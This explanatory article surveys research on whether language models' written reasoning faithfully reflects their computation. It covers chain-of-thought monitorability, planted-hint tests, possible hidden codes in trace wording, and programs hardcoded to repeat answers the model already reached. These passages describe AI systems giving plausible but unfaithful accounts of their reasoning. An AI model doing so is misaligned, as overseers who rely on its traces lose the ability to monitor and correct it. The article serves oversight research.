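# How well a language model's written reasoning reflects what it computes

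## Written reasoning, computation and what faithfulness means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question immediately or first write out steps in ordinary language. These steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the technique under that name and showed that it worked on a broad range of tasks without further training. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write a long trace before answering, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good final answers).

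People tend to read a trace as an account of how the model got its answer, and many papers depend on that being true. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument would fail if the traces did not reflect the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. Yet experiments since 2023, in which researchers planted hints in prompts or edited traces partway through, had already given reasons to doubt that traces reflect the computation. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes these experiments for lay readers.

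### How a model produces text

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. This run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The number of layers is fixed, so a hard token gets no more layers of processing than an easy one.

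The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the cycle as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the network and ⊕ means "joined to". They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word in each interval. To solve anything long, this person has to leave intermediate results on the board.

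The analogy is a little too strict, because later positions can also draw on the network's internal numbers for earlier words, which never appear as text. The network rebuilds these numbers each time it rereads the text (in practice the software stores them). But information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so if the top layer produces a result that the bottom layer needs, that result has to go through a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through the trace. A network of 60 layers can do at most 60 such steps before it writes something, and writing ten tokens raises the limit to about 600.

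So on hard problems the trace is a working part of the computation, but it can still describe that computation poorly. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all the earlier ones. For example, it computes 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The program needs every earlier number on its list, but the list contains none of the multiplications, so a reader who sees only 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 has the intermediate results without the method. If the program instead stored each number with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtracted the ten at the end, the reader would get the results wrong too.

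A second source of mismatch is that a network computes many things in parallel, while a trace presents steps one at a time. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may write out a long division while, according to Barez and colleagues, several of its components simultaneously retrieve a memorised fact, place the numbers in a multiplication table and compute the quotient. The text can follow at most one of these routes. The evidence comes mostly from small models, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that it may not carry over perfectly to large ones. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a complete record would amount to a transcript of the whole forward pass. Such a record would not be worth having, so it is reasonable to ask only that a trace contain the key factors and steps.

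How much a model needs its trace depends on its architecture and strength. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that standard designs cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without a trace. Davies and Bearman (2026) write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that by the autumn OpenAI had reported a "greatly expanded" range of tasks that its GPT-6 Astra model completes without one. Press reports attributed this to a looped design, which does more reasoning internally before it writes, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports.

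### One problem, four solutions

Here is a small word problem. A shop opens with 80 loaves. Each day it sells half the loaves it has, and then a baker delivers 20 more. How many loaves does the shop have after the third delivery?

A model can solve this in prose:

> Day one: half of 80 is 40, plus 20 makes 60. Day two: half of 60 is 30, plus 20 makes 50. Day three: half of 50 is 25, plus 20 makes 45. The shop has 45 loaves.

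It can instead write a program solution, also called a program of thought (PoT):

```
loaves = 80
for day in range(3):
    loaves = loaves // 2 + 20
print(loaves)
```

If a Python interpreter runs these lines, it prints 45. The lines are then executed code, where the model chose the method and the interpreter did the arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed splitting the work this way because small errors compound. A model that gets each addition right nine times in ten will get fifty in a row right less than 1% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, OpenAI's Codex model scored 19.7% when it answered directly, 63.1% when it wrote out steps in prose and 71.6% when it wrote programs that were executed. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 92.0% with prose and 97.2% with programs.

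The third way is simulated code. The model writes the same four lines of code, but no interpreter runs them. As in the prose version, the model does the arithmetic itself in text, writing that `loaves` is 60 after the first pass, 50 after the second and 45 after the third.

In the last case, the model answers "45" directly, with nothing written before it, so it must do all the computation in the forward pass that produces the number.

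Comparing the four helps to locate mistakes. Suppose the model takes "half" to mean half of the original 80 and subtracts 40 every day. This is a formulation error, and it leads to 20 loaves in both prose and code, because the interpreter carries out the plan even if it is wrong. If the model has the right plan but writes "half of 50 is 20" on the third day, it has made an execution error, which an interpreter would have prevented.

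The forms overlap somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that a model asked for a program could fall back on writing its reasoning in the program's comments, so they lowered the probability of the "#" sign to discourage this. An executed program fully records only what the interpreter did, and how the model came to write those four lines is as hidden as how it came to write the prose.

### Five properties of a trace

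A trace is correct if its steps are valid and its answer is right. The answer can be right even when a step is wrong. Barez and colleagues describe a trace that gives the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds it as 13 without comment and reaches the right perimeter. A trace is plausible if it convinces a reader, and legible if a reader can follow it. It is faithful to the degree that it matches the process that produced the answer, and complete to the degree that it includes what influenced the answer.

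Each of these can hold when another does not. The traces below are invented examples for the shop problem. In the last two rows, the prompt also contains a note from a teacher, "I got 45". The contents of the second column are assumed, since nobody could simply look them up for a real model.

| Trace | What produced the answer | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Half of 80 is 40, plus 20 is 60. Then 50. Then 45." | The puzzle was in the training data and the model retrieved 45. The steps played no part. | Correctness | Faithfulness |
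| "It sells 40 and gains 20, so it loses 20 a day. 80 − 60 = 20." | Exactly this subtraction. | Faithfulness | Correctness |
| "Half of 40 plus 20 is 40 again, so the stock settles at 40. Answer: 40." | Exactly this argument. (The stock does approach 40, but not by day three.) | Plausibility | Correctness |
| "90, 70, 60, 55. Answer: 45." | The day-by-day sum, with ten added to each stored number. | Faithfulness | Legibility |
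| "Bakers like multiples of nine, so 45." | A guess. | Legibility | Plausibility |
| "Half of the current stock goes each day: 60, 50, 45." | These steps, but the teacher's note settled what "half" meant. | Faithfulness | Completeness |
| "From the shop's figures and the teacher's note I used a formula: 40 + 40/2³ = 45." | The same figures and the note, but day by day and with no formula. | Completeness | Faithfulness |

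The most harmful confusion is between a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, and a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warned about this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, before chains of thought took their present form. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the forecast. They also argued that people can't rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew the model's process well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Because every explanation simplifies, they expected none to be completely faithful and called for judging faithfulness by degree.

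Researchers define faithfulness differently. Barez and colleagues require completeness as well as two causal conditions, that the steps matter to the conclusion and that the conclusion depends on the steps. The distinction in the table is narrower, which is useful because a trace can be accurate in what it contains and still leave out the deciding factor.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) gives a mathematical account of faithfulness. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. The trace is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer, meaning the entropy H(A | C) is low. It is complete if the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the trace is known, meaning the conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. It is necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. These three properties are independent. For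 example, if a model retrieves the answer 45 from memory and then writes flawless steps, its trace is sufficient but not necessary.

The reverse combination, in which a model needs its trace but the trace is incomplete, matters more in practice. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that needs its trace to convert a patient's laboratory values into familiar units, then takes the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. The diagnosis fails without the trace, but the trace never mentions age.

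Mathematical completeness is also weaker than completeness in the ordinary sense. Any trace that ends by stating the answer counts as complete, because the prompt then adds nothing further. This is true even if the teacher's note steered every step and the trace never mentions the note.

### Monitorability

A person overseeing a model often wants to know something narrower than how it computed its answer, such as whether it cheated on a test. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor, human or machine, can predict a specified property of a model's actions. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. The paper gives the example of a perfectly faithful output in French, which a monitor that knows no French could not understand. It scores monitorability as the true positive rate times the true negative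 rate, so a monitor that flags everything gets zero and one that flips a coin gets 0.25.

This definition does not require faithfulness, as an earlier example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. They imagined a system that claims to highlight the words that drove a model's decision, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. A user who noticed the pattern could spot every error, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model decided.

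Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for the gap in real models. In one study, DeepSeek-14B judged whether pieces of code had security flaws. Altering an internal direction linked to the step "identifies a vulnerability" changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the stated step played a part in the computation. A jury of three other models then graded the analyses. Although it had the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer, it gave the right grade 42% of the time, below the 53% it would have scored by grading every analysis "correct".

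In their other study, a monitor correctly identified which answers a planted hint had changed, but seven analyses of the model's internals found no compact mechanism behind the change, so the traces' faithfulness remained unverified. Neither study is conclusive. The effect on verdicts in the security study was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051), and in the hint study a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor. Still, evidence of monitorability cannot substitute for evidence of faithfulness, or the reverse. Developers have begun to report monitorability separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

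### What tests use in place of the computation

Anyone with a model's weights can print every number in a forward pass. But the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent, and no existing method turns them into a full account of why the model wrote what it wrote. Researchers therefore can't check written reasoning line by line against such an account. Every test of faithfulness uses something observable as a proxy for the true computation, and the choice of proxy affects the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave divergent results on the same data.

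Traces can be unfaithful in different ways, and Davies and Bearman pair three of these with tests. If the model settled on its answer before writing the reasons, a planted cue may expose this. If the model needs the extra forward passes but the words do not reflect what it computes in them, researchers can alter or remove parts of the trace and see whether performance drops as expected. If the exact wording carries a hidden code, paraphrasing the trace should break it.

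Each substitute can also mislead in its own way. Deleting a step the model used may leave the answer unchanged because the network can reach the same result by another route. An edited trace may be text the model would never have written, so a changed answer may reflect only the unusual input. Reading internal activity has a subtler problem, which Li and colleagues encountered when they trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. The probes detected the stated reasoning steps well, but so did classifiers that saw only the text. Since the trace was part of the model's input, the probes may have detected only the model's processing of its own words.

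| Substitute | What the researcher does | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another solution to the same problem | Compares prose with simulated code, executed code and a direct answer | Whether the model can produce a working method, and whether it needs written steps | Whether either text describes the process behind its answer |
| A changed trace | Deletes, corrupts or rewords steps and lets the model finish | Whether the answer depends on those steps | Whether the trace contains everything else that mattered |
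| A planted cue | Adds a hint that shifts the answer and looks for it in the trace | That the trace omitted a known influence | Whether the rest of the trace is faithful, even when it does mention the hint |
| Internal activity | Reads or alters activations while the model works | Whether information is present inside, and whether altering it moves the answer | The full process, and whether a reader of the trace could have seen it |

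## Comparing prose, simulated code and executed code on the same problems

Models often do better when they write a program for an interpreter to run than when they reason in prose. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) tested three fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 500 arithmetic word problems with six-digit numbers. The version that wrote prose got 38.4% right. The version that wrote Python programs got 95.0%, and the version that wrote programs in Lean, a language best known for checking mathematical proofs, got 94.6%.

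Executed code differs from prose in both the form of the solution and what carries it out, so better results with executed code don't establish that code is a better medium for reasoning. Writing a program may make the model set up the problem more carefully, or the setup may be just as good in prose and the interpreter may simply be better at multiplying six-digit numbers. Simulated code makes it possible to tell these explanations apart because the model carries out its own program, so the form changes but the executor does not.

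### The three-route study

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, built an experiment around this middle case. Each problem goes through three routes:

1. Prose. The prompt asks for reasoning and an answer, and forbids code.
2. Simulated code. The prompt is as close to the prose prompt as possible, but asks the model to write a Python function called `solution()`, reason in words about what the function would return, and then answer.
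3. Executed code. There is no new prompt. The researchers take the function out of the simulated-code response and run it in Python.

Simulated and executed code use the same program, so any difference in their accuracy comes from whether the model or an interpreter runs it. A difference between prose and simulated code is harder to explain. A simulated-code response also contains prose, so the comparison is between prose alone and prose preceded by a program. The model can also ignore its program and solve the problem directly, or work out the answer early and write it into the program (solver-like behaviour).

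The 40 tasks cover arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, graph problems and optimisation. They contain 1,113 problems, each with a single answer that software can check. Six models attempted each problem three times with different random seeds, making 20,034 attempts per route. The models were Codestral, which specialises in code, Mixtral 8x22B, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and 2.5. All are small or fairly old.

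| | The model works out the result | Python works out the result |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 17.21% | Not tested |
| Program | 17.37% | 48.84% |

Adding a program barely changed the average score, but running it nearly tripled the score. The advantage of executed code was also larger on harder problems, such as those with longer numbers.

### What the paired tests show

The researchers ran every problem through every route, so they could compare results problem by problem. They used the McNemar test, which is based only on the problems that one route got right and the other got wrong.

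In Liu and Ran's comparison of Python with Lean, Python alone was right on 16 questions and Lean alone on 14. If the two languages were equally good, each of those 30 questions would be like a coin flip. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 14 would then occur 85.55% of the time, because the only more even split, 15 to 15, has a 14.45% chance. The result therefore shows no sign of a difference between the languages (p = 0.8555).

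Tong and colleagues got p = 0.39 when they compared prose with simulated code. This alone is weak evidence that the two are equal, since a very small experiment would probably also give a high p-value. Their confidence interval, calculated with a cluster bootstrap, is more informative. They drew 1,113 problems at random, with repeats allowed, and kept all the attempts at each problem together, because 18 attempts at one problem are not 18 independent pieces of evidence. They then recalculated the gap, repeated the process many times, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

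The interval for the effect of adding a program is −0.30 to +0.61 percentage points, so any average effect on these tasks is probably below one point. The interval for the effect of running the program is +29.20 to +33.71 points. Both intervals apply to new problems of the same 40 kinds. Estimating how the results might vary on other kinds of task would require resampling whole tasks, which would probably widen the intervals.

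Results also varied between models. GPT-4o-mini did 1.2 points worse with simulated code than with prose (p = 0.007), while Codestral did 0.8 points better (p = 0.028). These per-model tests treat three attempts at the same problem as separate evidence, so the p-values are smaller than they should be. But in a larger run of 4,740 attempts instead of 3,339, Codestral's gain was 3.2 points, from 19.9% to 23.1%. The near-zero average therefore depends partly on which tasks and models the researchers included.

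### Where the 31-point gap comes from

The model can lose to Python by getting the wrong result from a good program. It can beat Python by giving the right answer despite a bad one. Tong and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let p be the share of programs that return the right answer in Python. Let e be the share of those good programs for which the model's own answer is wrong, and r the share of the bad programs for which the model's answer is right anyway. Then:

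- error rate with executed code = 1 − p
- error rate with simulated code = p·e + (1 − p)(1 − r)

Subtracting the first from the second leaves

gap = p·e − (1 − p)·r

This is true by definition and would hold for any data. What matters is the size of the two terms, which the researchers measured by counting how the two routes agreed and disagreed:

| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Total |
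|---|---|---|---|
| Program right in Python | 15.76% | 33.08% | 48.84% |
| Program wrong in Python | 1.61% | 49.55% | 51.16% |
| Total | 17.37% | 82.63% | 100% |

Executed code was right and simulated code wrong in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.61%, which accounts for the 31.47-point gap. The model wrote a working program in 48.84% of cases, and in about 68% of those it failed to give the answer that the program would have returned (e ≈ 33.08/48.84 ≈ 0.68). When the program was bad, the model still gave the right answer only about 3% of the time (r). Even that 3% may overstate how often the model noticed a mistake, because it includes cases where the program crashed and the model had perhaps ignored it from the start.

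So these models often wrote down a method that works and then could not carry it out, which is strong evidence of execution error for this particular gap. But the 68% covers very different kinds of failure. More than half of the gap, about 17 of the 31 points, comes from six tasks that are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. On these tasks, which include the travelling salesman problem and integer linear programming, executed code scored 69.7% and simulated code 16.8%. Python had access to scientific libraries, including PuLP, which can solve an integer linear program from a few lines that only state the problem. To simulate those lines, a model would have to do the solver's entire search in text. Failing at that is less like making a multiplication error than like failing to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where a short program produces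 an enormous number of moves.

Tong and colleagues call execution the bottleneck, which fairly describes the gap between the routes but not all the failures. In 49.55% of attempts, both the program and the model's own answer were wrong. A better executor would fix few of the programs that failed in Python. Of these, 70.4% ran and returned a wrong answer, 11.6% crashed, 9.3% had syntax errors and 8.7% ran out of time.

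Some of the failures, however, may be due to the scoring rather than the models. On ten of the 40 tasks, which contain 106 problems, all three routes scored zero. These tasks include sorting, and it is unlikely that six models, with three tries each, could not write a Python program that sorts a list. More likely, the scoring software required answers in a form that the programs did not produce. Leaving out the ten tasks raises the three scores to about 19.0%, 19.2% and 54.0%. It does not change the 68%, because none of the good programs came from those tasks, but it does affect whether the 49.55% can be used to measure how often models lack a method.

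### Whether the form matters

The similar results for prose and simulated code suggest that the form of a solution makes little difference. Tong and colleagues also tested this by having models translate their programs back into prose. They then gave a model the original question alone, with the prose reasoning it had originally written, or with the translation. If programs lacked something useful that prose contains, the translations should help less than the original prose. Both kinds of text raised accuracy, with no significant difference between them.

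An appendix reports a less favourable result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored lower with translations than with its original prose in all seven settings that the researchers tried. The model scored 32.7% with the question alone and 55.7% with its original prose. With translations, it scored 42.4% when the translator had seen no examples of good translations and 50.0% when it had seen five. In a separate run with ten examples, the model scored 56.5% with the original prose and 52.0% with the translations.

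This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the form does not matter. Part of the loss must come from poor translation, since the gap shrank from 13.3 to 5.7 points as the translator saw more examples. Another part could arise because prose reasoning usually includes worked-out intermediate values, while a program includes only the instructions for getting them. A model that receives a translated program still has to do all the calculation. If so, the gap reflects this remaining work more than the effect of prose as a form. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The lack of a significant difference in the main test does not settle the matter either, because two scores can differ even when their separate confidence intervals overlap.

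Tong and colleagues also prove that, in a simple linear model, code is never worse than prose. This result follows directly from their assumption that a prose solution contains the same essential information as a program, plus irrelevant variation in wording. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail when code leaves out something that matters.

Prose may have a small advantage on easier problems. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 school-level word problems, along with versions in which the names and numbers were changed. Prose scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the changed versions, while executed code scored 97.2% and 95.5%. In Tong and colleagues' study, the same model's score doubled from 23.6% to 47.1% when Python ran its programs. When the arithmetic is easy, the interpreter prevents few errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors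 comes from setting up the problem incorrectly.

In one of Kutakh's problems, a man buys "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which is confusing to write as an equation. On the changed versions, the two program-based methods failed 9 times out of 11 and prose failed twice. Overall, such differences were too small to be conclusive (p = 0.096 for how often changing a problem changed the result). In *INC-Math*, Xiong, Han and colleagues (2024) also found that models including GPT-4o-mini reasoned better in natural language than in code.

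### Stronger models and missing runs

Tong and colleagues repeated their comparison on 350 problems with two stronger models that newer ones have since replaced, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Executed code scored highest with both, but by smaller margins than before. However, many runs are missing from the results, and the number varies by route. For Opus, the prose score covers 330 problems, the simulated-code score 158 and the executed-code score 138.

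The table below shows the scores recalculated out of all 350 problems, first counting every missing run as wrong and then counting every one as right. It includes Grok Code Fast, one of the coding models the researchers tested separately.

| Model | Route | Right / scored | Missing runs left out | Missing runs wrong | Missing runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Prose | 149/350 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |
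| GPT-5.4 | Simulated code | 145/350 | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Executed code | 175/324 | 54.0% | 50.0% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prose | 174/330 | 52.7% | 49.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Simulated code | 116/158 | 73.4% | 33.1% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Executed code | 107/138 | 77.5% | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Grok Code Fast | Prose | 167/350 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Grok Code Fast | Simulated code | 167/350 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
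| Grok Code Fast | Executed code | 159/284 | 56.0% | 45.4% | 64.3% |

For GPT-5.4, the conclusion holds whether missing runs are left out or counted as wrong. Executed code leads prose by at least 7 points either way, and prose and simulated code are about equal. For Opus, executed code is best and prose is worst when missing runs are left out, but the order reverses when they are counted as wrong. Grok's executed code also falls from first place to last.

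How to count the missing runs depends on why they are missing, which Tong and colleagues do not explain. Their table for the coding models has the note "parse-normalized per arm", which suggests that they dropped responses whose format their software could not read. They may have done the same for GPT-5.4 and Opus. If Opus tended to produce unreadable responses on long, hard problems, the 158 scored problems are easier than average and 73.4% is too high. If a technical fault removed runs at random, leaving them out is reasonable.

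Opus scores 21 points higher with simulated code than with prose, which would contradict the study's main result if taken at face value. Tong and colleagues write that their results "generally hold" for these models. The evidence supports that claim for GPT-5.4, but for Opus it is inconclusive about how the routes rank.

### Earlier program-aided methods

Researchers have handed the calculation to an interpreter since at least 2022, when *PAL* (short for program-aided language models) and *Program of Thoughts* appeared within weeks of each other. In the PAL experiments, OpenAI's Codex scored 65.6% on GSM8K with prose and 72.0% with executed programs. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, accuracy fell below 25% with prose but only to about 61% with programs. In 16 of the 25 prose solutions they examined, the model used nearly the same reasoning as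 it had for the original numbers but got the arithmetic wrong.

They also tried simulated code, four years before Tong and colleagues, and got a very different result. With no interpreter, Codex scored 23.2%, far below prose and only slightly above the 19.7% it got by answering directly. The prompt's examples showed a program followed by its answer, without tracing the steps in between, which probably explains much of the difference. As in the whiteboard comparison, a model seems to need to write down its intermediate results, and the program's text does not contain them.

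*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. An older OpenAI model scored 57% when it wrote a program and gave only the final result, 63% when it also wrote down the variables' values as it went, and 72% when it reasoned in prose. The full Chain of Code method scored 84%. In this method, Python runs the lines it can, and the model supplies results for lines that require judgement, such as `is_fruit(object)`. Using Python alone scored only 48%, because many tasks depend on judgements that are hard to program.

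So the tie between prose and simulated code in Tong and colleagues' study does not hold in general. They found it for particular models, with a prompt that asked the models to reason through the program in words.

Tong and colleagues did not test prose with an outside tool doing the arithmetic, but the Program of Thoughts study provides some evidence on this combination. Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's prose solutions. This raised the GSM8K score by only 2.3 points, compared with 8.5 points for executed programs. Prose should have come closer if arithmetic were the only problem and the calculator had caught every mistake, but Chen and colleagues say the calculator step was too rigid to catch many of them. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining six-point gap comes from writing the solutions in prose rather than code.

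Another early study, *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), had a model write a formal plan and compared three ways of solving that same plan: answering directly, reasoning in writing, and using a symbolic solver. Written reasoning did better than direct answers, and the solver did much better than written reasoning on average, which agrees with Tong and colleagues' finding about execution.

Other researchers used an interpreter for faithfulness as well as accuracy. Faithful CoT, a 2023 method described in *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), translates a question into a chain of symbolic steps, which a solver such as a Python interpreter or a planner then solves. The answer comes from the written steps because the solver has no other input. *Logic-LM* (2023) uses a similar design for logic problems and describes its reasoning as faithful if the problem is formulated correctly.

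A translation can easily leave out information the solver needs. The 2025 survey gives an example with the rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and the fact that Harry read the book Walden. If the translation omits that Harry is a person and Walden is a book, the solver cannot conclude that Harry gained knowledge, even though it follows the written steps exactly.

### CodeAdapt

In all the main comparisons so far, the model writes its program without seeing the result of running it. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) let ordinary models alternate between prose and code for up to ten turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning or a piece of Python, and it sees the output of any code before continuing. It can use code to check an answer that it reached in prose, or rewrite a program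 that failed.

Their method, CodeAdapt, also gives the model two of its own solutions as worked examples. The model makes six attempts at each of five practice problems. The researchers keep the best three attempts per problem, test each one as an example on the other four problems, and choose the two that help most. None of this changes the model's weights, and the procedure costs less than $25 per model for all eight tasks.

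The researchers compared four ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. The tasks ranged from competition mathematics and logic puzzles to fixing typos and following detailed writing instructions.

| Ordinary model with CodeAdapt | Average score | Reasoning model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.2 | DeepSeek R1 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite Thinking | 53.0 |
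| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 59.6 | Qwen 3 30B Thinking | 63.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 53.4 | QwQ 32B | 48.9 |

CodeAdapt outperformed the reasoning models in three of the four pairs and used 10% to 81% fewer output tokens. By task, it scored higher on six of the eight, tied on the logic puzzles, and scored lower on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, where it averaged 48.8% and the reasoning models averaged 71.8%. An interpreter helps less when the main difficulty is working out how to approach the problem.

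Code was only part of the reason for these gains. With every task weighted equally, DeepSeek V3 scored 44.7 in plain prose, 50.1 with worked examples added, 50.6 with code added, and 70.1 with both. The examples seem to have taught the model how to use the interpreter. On one arithmetic puzzle, giving DeepSeek V3 the interpreter without examples lowered its score from 22.1% to 12.6%, and adding the examples raised it to 71.6%.

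The CodeAdapt results show that a low score in prose can badly underestimate what a model can do. On Collie, a test of writing under strict constraints, DeepSeek V3 scored 33.3% in prose and 77.9% with CodeAdapt. Much of the higher score was already within the model's reach, provided it could check its drafts. The results cannot show which form of reasoning is better, because CodeAdapt changes the form of the solution, the executor, the feedback and the examples at once. They also do not show that code can replace training for reasoning, since the reasoning models in the comparison had no interpreter.

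### A checklist for running the comparison

1. Run a program known to be correct on every task first, and make sure the scoring software accepts its output. If all routes score zero on a task, find out why before including it.
2. Choose problems that are hard enough for calculation to matter but easy enough for prose to get some of them right. If both language routes score near zero, a tie between them means little.
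3. Execute the same program that the model simulated. A fresh program would bring back the problem of changing two things at once.
4. Keep the model, the worked examples, the number of attempts and the length limit the same. In Liu and Ran's main experiment, prose had a limit of 256 tokens and Lean programs had 384.
5. Decide which libraries the programs may use. Report separately on programs that hand the main work to a library, because no model could reasonably simulate them.
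6. Check that the simulation follows the program. For example, change a constant in the program and see whether the model's answer changes accordingly.
7. If possible, include prose with an outside tool for the calculations, so that all four combinations of form and executor are present.
8. Record whether each run was right, wrong, unreadable, crashed, out of time or never returned. Set the rule for missing runs in advance, use the same denominator for every route, and give the best and worst cases.
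9. Publish how often both routes were right, both were wrong, and each was right alone. The two accuracy figures are not enough to calculate e and r.
10. Decide beforehand how small a difference would be too small to matter. Treat two routes as equal only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range.
11. When bootstrapping, keep all attempts at a problem together. Resample whole tasks if the conclusion is meant to apply to other kinds of task.
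12. Give results for each model and each task as well as the average, since effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

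## Whether the two solutions are independent, and what their agreement shows

A program solution is a useful check on a prose solution only if the model reached the two separately. Asking for a program does not guarantee this, because a reasoning model can solve the whole problem in its trace and then write a program around the answer. The program then only repeats the prose answer, so comparing the two does not test whether that answer is right.

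### Solving the problem before writing the program

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, measured how often models do this. They gave three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) four kinds of problem: finding a meeting time that suits several people, planning a day of visits to friends around a city, solving logic-grid puzzles, and rearranging stacks of blocks. They asked the models to write a program that finds the answer, and in most prompts told them to do so "rather than solving it yourself in prose". They left out closed models such as Claude and Gemini because the developers of those models release at most a summary of the trace.

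The models wrote some programs in Python, where the program does the search itself. They wrote others in a declarative language, where the program only states what counts as a solution and a separate solver looks for one. This produced 2,000 generations, each with a trace and a program.

The researchers define solver-like behaviour as text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. Restating the constraints or planning the code does not count. In one example, GPT-OSS had to find half an hour on a Monday when Emily, Melissa and Frank were all free. After going over the constraints, it worked through the three diaries in prose until only 9:00 to 9:30 was left. It then wrote a program that tried the possible start times one by one and found the same slot. The program used nothing from the earlier work, which took up 28% of the trace.

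The labelling scheme covers the trace, the program and the program's output. The researchers illustrate it with a seating problem in which Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann must be to the left of Bob, and Cy can't be in chair 1. The trace's final answer might be Ann in chair 1, Bob in chair 2 and Cy in chair 3.

| Part | Label | What it means for the seating problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | A1: solver-like or not | Solver-like if the trace tries people in chairs |
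| Trace | A2: complete or partial | Complete if all three people get a chair |
| Program | B1: hardcoded | Prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" and computes nothing |
| Program | B2: partly fixed | Puts Ann in chair 1 because the trace did, then searches for the other two |
| Program | B3: steered | Searches all arrangements, in an order chosen so that the trace's answer comes up first |
| Program | B4: independent | Searches all arrangements under both rules |
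| Output | C1: match | Whether the program prints the trace's answer |
| Output | C2: correct | Whether the trace's answer obeys both rules |

Simple scripts assigned the C labels, and another language model, Gemma 4 31B, assigned the rest. Gemma agreed with a human annotator on 103 of 110 paragraphs. The evidence for the program labels is weaker. A human agreed with 38 of 40 of them, but had seen Gemma's reasons before judging.

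Solver-like behaviour appeared in 85% of the traces and took up 24% of the reasoning tokens. In 77% of all traces, the solver-like paragraphs alone contained a complete answer. The behaviour increased with problem size on two of the four tasks. On the visit-planning task, it rose from about 3,900 tokens per trace for the smallest third of problems to about 11,000 for the largest third, even though handing the search to a program should help most on large problems.

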